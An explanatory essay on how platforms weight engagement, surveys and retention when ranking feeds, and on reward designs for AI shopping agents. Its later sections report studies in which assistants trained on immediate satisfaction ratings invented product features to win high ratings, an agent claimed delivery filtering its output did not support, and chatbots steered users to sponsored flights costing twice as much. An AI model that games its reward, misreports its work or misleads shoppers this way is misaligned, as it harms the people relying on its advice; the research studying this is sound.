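The social network X publishes the code for its main feed as xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026). According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a guide to that code, the ranking model makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, each second of viewing 0.004, and reporting the post −234. The weights apply to predicted probabilities, so it is wrong to conclude, as some people have, that one report cancels 468 likes. The large weights partly make up for how rare some actions are. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance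 of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.023.

The choice of weights can decide the ranking. In this made-up example, a click has a weight of 1 and a second of viewing has a weight of 0.005.

| | Chance of click | Expected viewing | Chance of purchase | Score if a purchase has weight 5 | Score if a purchase has weight 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty lamp | 20% | 40 seconds | 1% | 0.450 | 0.600 |
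| Plain lamp | 8% | 15 seconds | 3% | 0.305 | 0.755 |

The novelty lamp ranks first until the weight on purchases passes 12.25, after which the plain lamp ranks first. Neither score depends on whether buyers were still happy with the lamp a year later.

Companies would like to find the weights that maximise retention, the number of users who keep coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with people from seven large platforms, who had no agreed method for doing this. Testing different combinations of weights takes too many long experiments. Past data are misleading because people with a lot of free time both click more and return more, whatever the platform shows them.

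### From clicks to viewing time to mixed scores

Ranking videos by clicks rewards tempting titles even when the videos disappoint. In 2012 YouTube began to combine clicks with viewing time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. Viewing time is also an imperfect measure, because trashy videos can hold people's attention. YouTube has also lowered the ranking of "tabloid-style" videos and begun to use predicted answers to satisfaction surveys in its rankings.

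In 2018 Facebook switched to a ranking score built around "meaningful social interactions", which favoured posts that people would discuss over ones they would passively watch. But people also discuss things that make them angry. Cunningham and colleagues recount that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts higher.

Each change repaired a fault in the previous score, yet companies kept ranking mainly by predicted engagement (clicks, likes, viewing time and so on) because it keeps people on the platform. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over the next three months. It is harder to say whether they missed anything they valued.

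### Why behaviour can mislead

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that platforms that sincerely want to make their users happy can still fail them. It gives the example of a host watching what a guest eats at a party. If the guest finishes a bowl of salad, the host is right to refill it. If the guest finishes a bowl of potato chips, the host may again take the empty bowl as a sign that the guest wants more, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

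In their model, a user looks at one item after another. The user's deliberate side gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Time spent on an item could have produced a value W elsewhere. The user also has an impulsive side, which carries on to the next item with probability p whether or not the deliberate side wants to. On average,

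items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wanted, and the second covers the part that happened on impulse. A user who expects a negative net benefit does not visit.

If v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0, the user views five items and gains 5. The platform could lengthen the visit to nine items by finding content that stays interesting for longer, which raises q to 8/9 and the user's gain to 9. Or it could find content that is harder to put down, which raises p to 0.8. That also gives a visit of nine items, but the user's gain falls to 1. The platform can't tell these cases apart by session length, its main measure. If it keeps raising p, visits keep getting longer until they reach ten items, where the user gains nothing. If p rises any further, the user quits the platform altogether.

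Engagement is still a useful guide in some cases. Kleinberg and colleagues show that when content that is harder to put down is also more valuable, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. However, the platform can't tell from session length when it has passed that point.

Time spent shopping is similarly ambiguous, because someone who looks at lamps for an hour may be enjoying it or may be unable to find a decent one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Microsoft deliberately made Bing's search results worse. Users put more effort into refining their searches, which could be mistaken for engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

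### What people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what people engage with (their revealed preferences) with what they say they want (their stated preferences). The researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

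Users rated the tweets chosen by the engagement ranking slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also selected tweets that were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile to the other political side (by 0.24). Engagement was therefore a weak but usable proxy for stated preference in general, but a harmful one for political tweets, where anger attracts replies.

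The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by the answers and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the other side hardly fell. The original twenty may have included few civil tweets from opponents, since half of them had been selected for engagement.

A later study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), suggests that this side effect is avoidable. Young adults arranged their own news feeds, which differed from the engagement-maximising feed even more than random feeds did, yet contained a similar amount of material from opposing viewpoints. How people specify their preferences also matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48% of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted,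 while 29% preferred the baseline feed. People who set up their feed through a structured manual process were split almost evenly between that feed and the baseline.

Stated preferences are also limited by what people know when they give them. A person can judge a tweet fairly well after reading it, but a shopper who asks for "more lamps like this one" knows how the lamp looks and nothing about its hinge.

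### Surveys and models that predict the answers

Surveys try users' patience. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou shows a one-question survey on about 0.5% of video views and that fewer than 2% of people respond. Because this yields less than one answer per 10,000 views, platforms train a model on the answers they have to predict everyone else's.

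The survey answers are so few that the far larger volume of click and viewing data can easily outweigh them in training. To prevent this, Kuaishou gives the answers their own small set of adjustable parameters, then trains the main ranker to put videos that people called satisfying above those they didn't. In a seven-day test in two parts of the app, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and dissatisfied ones fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Viewing time rose by about half a percent in both.

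Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes larger gains on Facebook's short videos. Meta surveyed users about how well a video matched their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Facebook's older rules, and a model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These results suggest that the older objective missed improvements that would have benefited both the company and its users.

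The predictions are still rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that such models typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which is close to the correlation between star ratings and laboratory tests. Survey answers also depend on whether the question asks if a post angers the respondent or if it would anger others, and respondents rarely choose anything below four on five-point scales.

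The timing of a survey can also bias it. Kuaishou surveys people only after they have watched seven seconds or half of a video, so the answers leave out videos that people skip at once. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses Kuaishou's survey-trained ranker to test a correction for bias in satisfaction data, and reports gains in "true user satisfaction". But the online test measured these gains by retention, viewing time, likes and similar behaviour, the same kinds of signals that the surveys were supposed to improve on.

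Random surveys are harder to game than likes, because the platform decides whom to ask and a seller can't send hired raters. The model that predicts survey answers is easier to game than the surveys. Meta's model uses the main ranker's engagement predictions as inputs, so anyone who can inflate those may also inflate predicted satisfaction. A platform can also game its own survey by trying different wordings until one gives the answer it wants. Participants in the workshop said platforms can look for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial ranking change.

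Meta's researchers have also tested which survey question best predicts whether people return to the platform. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked users how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Adding the answers to a model that predicts next-day returns raised its accuracy from 78% to 83%. Adding answers about whether a video was worth the user's time or matched their interests did not significantly improve the model.

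That finding is useful for Meta but slightly worrying for users, since "worth your time" seems closer to what they get out of a video. In a 14-day test, ranking partly by predicted answers to the new question reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6% and raised sessions per user by just 0.03%. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that neither result shows that users benefit in the longer run.

### Later outcomes and early substitutes for them

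A company could skip the survey and train on whether users return weeks later. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, this should work better than training on session length, because the user's deliberate side decides whether to visit at all. But the user in the earlier example returns whether a visit brings a gain of 9 or 1, so retention rules out only content that makes visiting worse than staying away.

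Return visits are also hard to train on. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) notes that they are rare and delayed, and that no single recommendation deserves all the credit for one. It proposes finding behaviour within a session that correlates with later returns and rewarding that instead. That behaviour is a proxy for return visits, which are themselves a proxy for user satisfaction.

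Pinterest trained its recommender to favour items that people would save and look at again. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on saved items that people revisited rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Going back to a saved lamp a week later is probably better evidence of interest than clicking on it once, though it still comes before any purchase. A platform could also inflate the measure by sending reminders about saved items.

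Most companies test a change for a few days to three months and extrapolate from the results. Sigerson and colleagues collected the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, who mostly thought this works. The experts said a change that helps in the short run rarely does harm in the long run, and that the early value of the outcome a company cares about is often hard to beat as a predictor of its later value.

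The best public evidence comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that conclusions from 14 days of data agreed with those from day 63 about 95% of the time. But of the changes that had proved beneficial by day 63, the early data identified only 79% in one analysis and 65% in another. Overall agreement can still be high because most changes have no clear effect, and it is easy for the early and later conclusions to agree on those.

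The exceptions are rare, but they matter for shopping because they include changes to quality signals and prices. In two cases at Facebook, a two-week test would have got the direction of the long-term effect wrong. In the first, Facebook removed some of its quality signals for a random group of users, and removing the signals against clickbait had the biggest effect. The group saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but was less active than other users after two years. In the second, Facebook sent fewer, more relevant notifications, and time spent fell at first but was higher a year later.

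Long experiments are the only reliable way to catch such reversals, but engineers have to maintain an old version of the product, and some users go without improvements for months. Estimating long-term effects from past behaviour avoids these problems but is less reliable. When researchers compared such estimates with the results of a 21-month experiment on advertising at the music service Pandora, some estimates had the wrong sign.

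Early substitutes for long-term measures are also easy to game, sometimes unintentionally. Suppose engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60 in past experiments. A team that wants a good result can send everyone a notification every seven days. Engagement on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer predict engagement on day 60 well. This is an example of Goodhart's law caused by the company's own team rather than an outside seller.

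### Quality scores

A platform can also score items for quality regardless of whether a particular user is likely to engage with them. Google pays people to rate search results against written guidelines, and Facebook has used professional raters and measures of how much traffic a website gets from outside Facebook. Another approach is to reward posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than those popular with one side.

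Quality scores often reduce engagement at first. When YouTube lowered the ranking of trashy videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising relative to a comparison group. A company has to accept the early loss, pay raters and define quality, which is easier when the problem is spam than when it is a matter of taste.

Negative feedback, such as clicking an "x" to hide a post, is easier to collect. People seldom use it, but Facebook found in 2022 that ranking partly by predicted dislikes raised its "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3%. Users can abuse these controls by reporting or hiding posts to bury them for everyone else. Some platforms therefore limit how much these signals count, or give more weight to users whose past reports were reliable.

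A store has better data for a quality score than a video site does, because buyers return products that break or claim on the warranty. Return rates would identify a lamp that often arrives faulty, but using them as a score risks the cobra effect described earlier, and most return periods end long before a lamp's hinge fails. Warranty claims cover a longer period, but they arrive too late to help the first buyers, and by then the seller may have replaced the lamp with a new model.

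## Shopping assistants trained on satisfaction scores and purchases

A recommender only chooses which products to show people, while a shopping assistant also describes them. Training an assistant to please shoppers can therefore change what it tells them about a product as well as which product it picks. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. In RLHF, people, or an AI model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers, and the chatbot learns to give the kind they prefer.

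### Ratings given right after the chat

Liang and colleagues built a simulated marketplace where a shopper chooses among three products of one type, such as televisions or dishwashers. The shopper has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions also wants the lowest price. The assistant has a table of each product's price and eight features, some marked "not specified". The shopper can't see the features, and sometimes can't see the prices, so they have to ask the assistant. After the chat, the shopper buys one of the products or nothing.

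The true utility of the outcome is

- 0 if the shopper buys nothing
- −1 if the shopper buys a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- the lowest price of any product that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid, if the shopper buys one that does

In one example, television A costs $1,860 and C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. B costs $1,010 and its resolution isn't specified. Buying C scores 1, buying A scores 0.77, and buying B presumably scores −1.

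The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models that are now long out of date. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the shopper and the judge, which read a shopper's chats with two stores' assistants and picked the more satisfying one. The researchers collected 10,000 of these comparisons and used them to train the assistants by two methods, PPO and DPO. In PPO, a reward model is trained on the comparisons and then scores the assistant's new answers during training. DPO has no reward model and adjusts the assistant directly towards the answers that the judge preferred.

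The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction converted to a five-point scale. Hindsight feedback here means the judge also learned whether the purchased product met the requirement.

| Training method | When the judge gave feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the chat | 4.9 | −0.71 |
| PPO | With hindsight | 3.8 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the chat | 4.9 | −0.51 |
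| DPO | With hindsight | 3.7 | +0.18 |

Training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction to nearly perfect levels while true utility fell. True utility averaged −0.71, and only a product that fails the shopper's requirement can score below zero, so at least 71% of shoppers bought such a product. On average, shoppers would have done much better to buy nothing.

The assistants achieved this by claiming features that the products didn't have. In the television example, the assistant told the shopper that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest option that did. In another case, none of the three televisions had 8K, but the assistant said that two did. Nobody had told the assistant to sell more televisions, so this is specification gaming in the strict sense.

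Restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses showed the same pattern. The behaviour also seems to have spread slightly beyond sales. After training only on the marketplace, Llama-3-8B's accuracy at recognising invented answers in a general question-answering test fell from 57% to 50%. When trained with hindsight feedback instead, it scored 58%.

The hindsight result of +0.18 is a big improvement, but it isn't very good. If products are equally likely to have, lack or not specify a given feature, at least one of three products will have it about 70% of the time. A shopper who got complete and honest advice could then average about 0.70.

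### The same assistants with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and gave each person one of ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate feedback and half one trained with hindsight. Both assistants were based on Llama-3-8B and trained with DPO. Participants asked about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the assistant. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep or return the product.

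| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given right after the chat hardly differed between the two assistants, so a company that collected only those ratings would have no reason to prefer the honest one. The ratings had no detectable correlation with true utility for the assistant trained on immediate feedback. They did correlate with it for the honest assistant, probably because shoppers who had heard the truth had accurate information to base their ratings on.

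The participants weren't spending their own money, and they learned the outcome from a message on a screen rather than by using the television. The researchers had also generated the answers in advance. These simplifications probably matter little for the main finding, that people can't rate an assistant's honesty about facts they can't check.

A separate study tested whether Llama-3.1-70B was a reasonable substitute for human judges. In all ten scenarios, it preferred the same store as the majority of 30 participants. Ten scenarios aren't many, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten.

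### Why hindsight removes the incentive to mislead

A shopper who rates an assistant right after a chat has to predict how the purchase will turn out. The assistant influences that prediction, so it can raise its score by making the shopper too optimistic. With hindsight feedback, the shopper rates the assistant after seeing how the purchase turned out. The assistant can still influence what the shopper buys, but not how well the product performs.

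Suppose a shopper needs a lamp that clamps to the desk. Buying a lamp with a clamp would leave them $20 better off, and buying one without would leave them $20 worse off. The listing for one lamp doesn't mention a clamp, and only a quarter of such lamps have one, so buying it would lose the shopper $10 on average. If the assistant says it doesn't know, the shopper buys nothing. If it claims that the lamp has a clamp, the shopper becomes 95% sure and buys it, expecting to gain $18.

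An immediate rating rewards the false claim because an apparent gain of $18 looks better than no gain. Feedback given in hindsight rewards honesty instead, because the false claim actually leads to a $10 loss.

Companies can't easily wait months for each outcome, and it would be unethical to let people buy bad televisions just to collect training data. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the outcome with a model that predicts what happens after the purchase, and the judge sees this prediction before giving feedback. The model must make its prediction without reading the chat, because the assistant's messages could otherwise mislead the model just as they could mislead the shopper.

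The simulation doesn't have to be perfect. If the model estimated that 40% of these lamps had a clamp, it would value the purchase at −$4, and honesty would still score higher. Liang and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the assistant's own underlying model, which predicted outcomes less accurately. With PPO, true utility was +0.12, compared with +0.18 with the larger model and −0.71 with immediate feedback. A company may therefore get most of the benefit without a much better model than its assistant.

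### Where the argument could fail

The argument for simulated hindsight depends on the assumption that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the assistant says. If that holds, the assistant can't cause mistakes, but it can still exploit them. If the simulator's estimate were wrongly that 60% of the lamps had a clamp, it would value the purchase at +$4. The assistant would then score higher by getting the shopper to buy the lamp, and the easiest way to do that is to claim the lamp has a clamp. Over many rounds of training, an assistant might learn which products the simulator overrates and push those.

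This is more likely if the assistant and simulator share the same underlying model, because they would tend to be wrong about the same products. In the marketplace, simulating an outcome mostly meant checking whether a product had a listed feature. Predicting whether a lamp's hinge will last for two years would be much harder, and the simulator would probably have to rely on the same star ratings as the assistant.

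The judge also has to look far enough ahead. Liang and colleagues prove that judgments approach the ideal as the period of hindsight gets longer, with an error that depends on at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best outcome in one period − worst outcome in one period) / (1 − γ)

Here N is the number of periods that the judge sees, and γ is how much the shopper values each period relative to the one before. If a period is a month and γ is 0.99, the limit after two years is still 78% of the largest possible difference in total utility. The limit is very cautious because the formula allows for a product that lasts forever. But it shows that a patient shopper needs a lot of hindsight, and a simulation of the first week would not include the broken hinge.

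How closely satisfaction tracks true utility also depends on what information the judge has about the alternatives. In most of the experiments, the judge received information only about the purchased product. In one case, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Dishwashers A and B both had them, but A cost $950 and B cost $770. The assistant trained with hindsight said that only A qualified. The shopper bought A, and in the simulated outcome, it had adjustable racks. The utility formula gives this purchase 0.81 instead of 1, but the feedback couldn't reflect the wasted $180. When the judge had full information about all the products, satisfaction and true utility moved together.

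Shoppers who didn't buy a product learned nothing more about it afterwards, so this kind of feedback would not correct an assistant that wrongly talked someone out of a good lamp. An assistant might also learn to lower expectations, for example by saying that most lamps sag a little, so that shoppers are pleased with whatever they get, though the experiments didn't test for that.

### Rewards that count matched requirements

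Most reward designs published for shopping agents in 2026 do not score agents on whether the shopper is satisfied. One common alternative is to list what the shopper wants and count how much of it the chosen product provides. *ShopSimulator* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of counting. Its simulated shop contains over 1.3 million products from the Chinese site Taobao, though the agents trained on a smaller selection. Each task has one correct product, with a category, a set of attributes, options such as size and colour, and a price limit.

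The additive reward is the share of requirements met, multiplied by a score for how well the category matches:

additive = category × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if within the price limit) / (number of requirements)

The multiplicative reward treats each group separately, so failing one group completely brings the whole score to zero:

multiplicative = category × (share of attributes matched) × (share of options matched) × (1 if within the price limit, otherwise 0)

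Suppose a shopper wants a lamp with a dimmer, a warm light and a long arm, in the clamp version, for no more than $50. The table shows the scores of four lamps that each miss at least one of these requirements.

| What is wrong with the lamp | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|
| It has a stand instead of a clamp | 0.80 | 0 |
| It has a short arm | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| It has no dimmer and a cold light | 0.60 | 0.33 |
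| It costs $51 | 0.80 | 0 |

If the desk has no room for a stand, the first lamp is useless to this shopper and the third is only slightly disappointing, yet the additive reward scores the first higher. The multiplicative reward scores the third higher, but only because the store lists the clamp as an option. If the shopper's firm need were the long arm, which is one of three attributes, both rewards would still score the lamp with a short arm above the one with no dimmer. The multiplicative reward also gives a lamp $1 over the limit a score of zero. Neither formula accounts for which requirements are firm.

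Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with each reward. They also tried having it imitate 6,000 successful GPT-4.1 sessions before training it with the multiplicative reward. The table shows how often the agents' purchases met every requirement.

| Type of task | Untrained | Additive | Multiplicative | Imitation, then multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete request | 14.1% | 28.1% | 30.2% | 38.9% |
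| One request plus a shopper profile | 17.2% | 33.0% | 38.4% | 57.3% |
| Conversation | 6.5% | 18.6% | 22.3% | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus a shopper profile | 13.6% | 28.4% | 28.3% | 34.4% |

Multiplying the shares worked better than adding them on three types of task and about equally well on the fourth. Wang and colleagues think this is because the multiplicative reward concentrates training on whichever group of requirements the agent handles worst. The change is easy to make, but the gain was fairly small, and first training the agent to imitate good sessions helped more.

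*Shopping Companion* (2026) describes a reward with three equally weighted parts. An AI judge counts how many of the shopper's preferences a product matches, and the agent also earns points for useful searches and for using the right format. An agent can therefore earn a fair amount for searching well even if it chooses the wrong product. Rewarding intermediate steps makes learning easier but adds more proxies to the reward.

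An agent can get a perfect score under any of these designs by choosing a lamp that meets every stated requirement but falls apart in a year. Counting requirements does make it harder for an agent to score well just by being charming, which was the weakness of immediate satisfaction ratings.

### The purchased product as the right answer

Stores have millions of records of what people actually bought, and some use these instead of a list of requirements. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, used about 7,000 sessions from Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com. They kept only sessions that ended in a purchase and treated the purchased product as the right answer. The agent ranks up to ten products, and if the purchased one is among them, the reward is

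reward = 1 / log₂(rank + 1)

A model earns a reward of 1 for ranking the purchased product first, 0.63 for ranking it second and 0.29 for ranking it tenth. After training, Qwen3-8B ranked the purchased product first in 41% of test sessions, up from 27%.

In one session, a shopper looking for a friend's birthday gift bought a preserved rose in a box. The untrained agent mostly suggested skincare products, while the fully trained one ranked the rose first. The trained agent appears to have better judgment about gifts, but the data can't show whether the friend liked the rose or whether the night-light it ranked second would have been a better present.

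Because a purchase costs money, it is probably better evidence of what someone wants than a click is. But it happens before the shopper has used the product. In Liang and colleagues' marketplace, most people who dealt with the dishonest assistant bought something that didn't meet their needs, and under this reward every one of those purchases would count as a right answer. Purchases also depend on what the store displayed and what its earlier agent recommended, so a new agent may learn to repeat the old one's preferences. The training data leaves out sessions without a purchase, so the agent never learns from cases where the best advice was to buy nothing. A store could fix part of this by removing purchases that customers later returned.

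Zhang and colleagues added a second stage that learns from what shoppers say next. If a shopper replies "too expensive", an AI model identifies what was wrong with the agent's previous answer. A copy of the agent that has seen this reply then guides the original towards a better answer. This also uses hindsight, but only from the next message in the chat. The second stage raised the share of answers that fixed the shopper's complaint, as rated by an AI judge, to 60%, from 57% after the first stage and about 55% before training.

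One of their examples is a reason for some caution about that judge. A shopper wanted only men's outfits that could arrive the same day. The agent's original answer listed several sets, all marked as arriving the next day. After training, the agent said it had filtered for same-day delivery, and it recommended sets from some of the same brands. The judge marked the problem as solved. The agent may have found faster listings, but the example gives no delivery dates to support its claim. An agent trained to satisfy this judge could learn to claim same-day delivery whether or not it was true.

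### Penalties for unsupported claims

A developer can also penalise false claims directly. Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *RealWorldShop*, trained a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, with a reward that combines several parts:

reward = task completed + claims supported by the catalogue + requirements met + tools used correctly − penalties

The penalties cover unsupported claims about products, needless searches and unsafe transactions, among other things. Yang and colleagues don't say how large each part is, although the sizes largely determine whether the penalty works. Suppose completing a task earns 1 point, and a false claim raises the chance of completing it from 50% to 70%. If a checker catches 60% of false claims, lying pays unless the penalty is more than

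0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 points

If the checker caught only 20% of false claims, the penalty would have to be more than 1 point.

For each request, the agent makes eight attempts, and the training method rewards those that score above the group's average. If all eight make the same unsupported claim, the penalty lowers all eight scores equally and the agent learns nothing from it. The penalty therefore works best on unsupported claims that the agent makes in only some of its attempts.

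A check against the catalogue also can't catch a seller's own false claims. If a seller invents a feature, an agent that repeats it from the listing will pass the check. A penalty for unsupported claims also might not discourage an agent from leaving out an inconvenient fact, as in the dishwasher case.

Training raised the model's success rate from 55% to 65% in conversations with simulated shoppers, as judged by GPT-5.5. Yang and colleagues got a larger gain, to 71%, by adding software around the untrained model that tracks what the shopper has said, decides when to search, and checks the answers. Combining the software with training raised success to 82%. One of the software's checks rewrites unsupported product claims as uncertain ones before the shopper sees them. Removing this check and two related ones lowered success to 68%. The checks may be more dependable than a penalty because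 they still apply when training has failed to make the agent honest.

A session in RealWorldShop succeeds only if it ends in a purchase decision, so a shopper who leaves without one counts as a failure even if nothing in the catalogue was worth buying. Liang and colleagues' formula is better in this respect because it ranks buying nothing above buying the wrong thing.

### A judge that writes its own criteria

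To someone with a crowded desk, a lamp's clamp matters more than its dimmer, and a fixed formula can't account for that. *E-GenRM* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's shopping sites Taobao and Tmall, describes a reward model trained to work out what matters for each request. The model reads the conversation and the shopper's history, writes a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1, and scores two possible answers on each criterion. It then picks the answer with the higher weighted total.

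For the lamp request, the model might give the clamp a weight of 0.5, the price 0.2 and the other three features 0.1 each. The lamp with a stand would then score 0.5, and the one with no dimmer and a cold light would score 0.8. The model could also give a lamp that costs $51 nearly full marks for price. But because the total is still a sum, the lamp with a stand would score higher again if the model gave the clamp less weight than the dimmer and warm light combined.

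To train this judge, Sun and colleagues collected a month of shoppers' behaviour on Taobao and worked backwards from each purchase. An AI model turned the searches and comparisons before the purchase into a conversation with an imaginary agent. At each step, the preferred answer fitted what the shopper did next, and the other answer contained a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong fact or a forgotten preference. The judge got a reward for choosing the preferred answer and a smaller one if the facts it cited were in the evidence. When the researchers removed the first reward, the accuracy of a smaller version of the judge fell from 73% to 54%. Removing the second lowered it only to 70%. So the judge writes sensible criteria, but much of what it learns about a good answer comes from what people bought.

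On 373 test cases labelled by e-commerce experts, the full version agreed with the experts 82.6% of the time, or 87.4% when it could look up product information and reviews. The best competing method reached 80.4%. The experts had also seen what each shopper did next, so their labels aren't independent of purchases either.

Sun and colleagues then used the judge to train a shopping agent on Taobao and tested it on real shoppers for 14 days. Satisfaction rose by 2.33 percentage points, the rate of "effective" shopping assistance by 1.39 points, and the share of answers with product cards by 7.47 points. A test on real shoppers is more convincing than any simulation, but this one again measures success partly by satisfaction. The dishonest assistant in Liang and colleagues' marketplace would have scored very well on that measure. Nothing suggests that Taobao's agent was lying, and a judge that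 checks facts should make lying less likely, but the reported results don't include returns or what buyers thought of their purchases a month later.

Some of the gain in satisfaction may also have come from speed, because the slowest responses became about 18% faster. In a separate offline evaluation, an agent trained with the new judge scored 0.529 for fitting shoppers' personal preferences, while one trained with an expert-calibrated Gemini judge scored 0.528. The first agent had a clearer lead in product suitability and answer quality.

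### What companies disclose

Alibaba and JD.com researchers have published a lot about how they train shopping agents, including many of the reward formulas. OpenAI has published much less. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) says the tool ran on a version of GPT-5 mini trained with reinforcement learning for shopping tasks. OpenAI trained it to read trusted sites, cite reliable sources and combine information from many of them, but the announcement doesn't describe the reward.

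OpenAI tested the tool's accuracy by measuring the percentage of recommended products that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour and material. Like the rewards that count matched requirements, this measure ignores anything the user didn't mention. If OpenAI used something similar in training, the tool would have had little incentive to charm people, but also little incentive to check for problems they hadn't mentioned, such as weak hinges.

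OpenAI's help page *Using shopping research in ChatGPT* lists some of the factors that decide the order of merchants once a user has picked a product, including availability, price, quality and whether the merchant makes the product or is its main seller. The page doesn't define quality. In October 2026, OpenAI reported 10% more engagement with a tool that suggests matching sports merchandise on the Fanatics stores. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Reports 10% Engagement Gain for Fanatics Shopping Tool* (2026) notes that OpenAI neither defined engagement nor connected it to purchases.

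Liang and colleagues believe that companies train shopping chatbots, such as Amazon's Rufus, on satisfaction with the conversation rather than on how purchases turn out. Their understanding may be out of date.

Some companies can collect hindsight feedback more easily than others. Amazon, Taobao and JD.com already know which products customers return. When OpenAI launched its shopping tool, users had to go to a retailer's site to buy anything, so OpenAI would often not have known what they bought. It can now see what people buy through ChatGPT Wallet, so it could ask them a month later whether they were satisfied with the product.

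## How sponsorship changes what agents recommend

Sponsorship can lower or raise a product's chance of being recommended, depending on how the agent learns of it. In ACES, the mock shop, a "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chance of being picked. But when an operator uses standing instructions to ask an agent to favour certain sellers, most models do so, even if the favoured product costs about twice as much.

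These results are compatible. The agent reads a sponsored label as part of the page and weighs it along with the price and star rating. The label is mild evidence against a product, since the seller had to pay for the placement. An instruction to favour sponsors comes from the operator, usually in the system prompt, a text the company places before every conversation and shoppers don't normally see. Developers train models to give this text more authority than anything on a web page. Similarly, a shop assistant might distrust advertisements but still promote the house brand because the manager asked.

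In the experiments below, the researchers wrote the sponsorship instruction themselves. The results show what models do when an operator asks them to favour sponsors, but not whether any company has asked its shopping agent to do this.

### A flight at twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 models as booking assistants for a travel site. The system prompt named a few airlines as sponsors, chosen at random in each trial, and suggested giving their flights priority without strictly requiring it. When a user asked for a flight, the assistant could recommend a sponsored one or a much cheaper unsponsored one.

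Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference. The leading companies have since released newer models.

An assistant that recommends the sponsored flight is doing roughly what its operator asked, but obedience is a harder explanation when the operator asks for the opposite. When the researchers told the assistants to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more than before, often over 90% of the time. Most other models shifted toward the customer's interest, though many still didn't put the customer entirely first. An honest operator therefore can't assume that one sentence in the system prompt will protect its customers.

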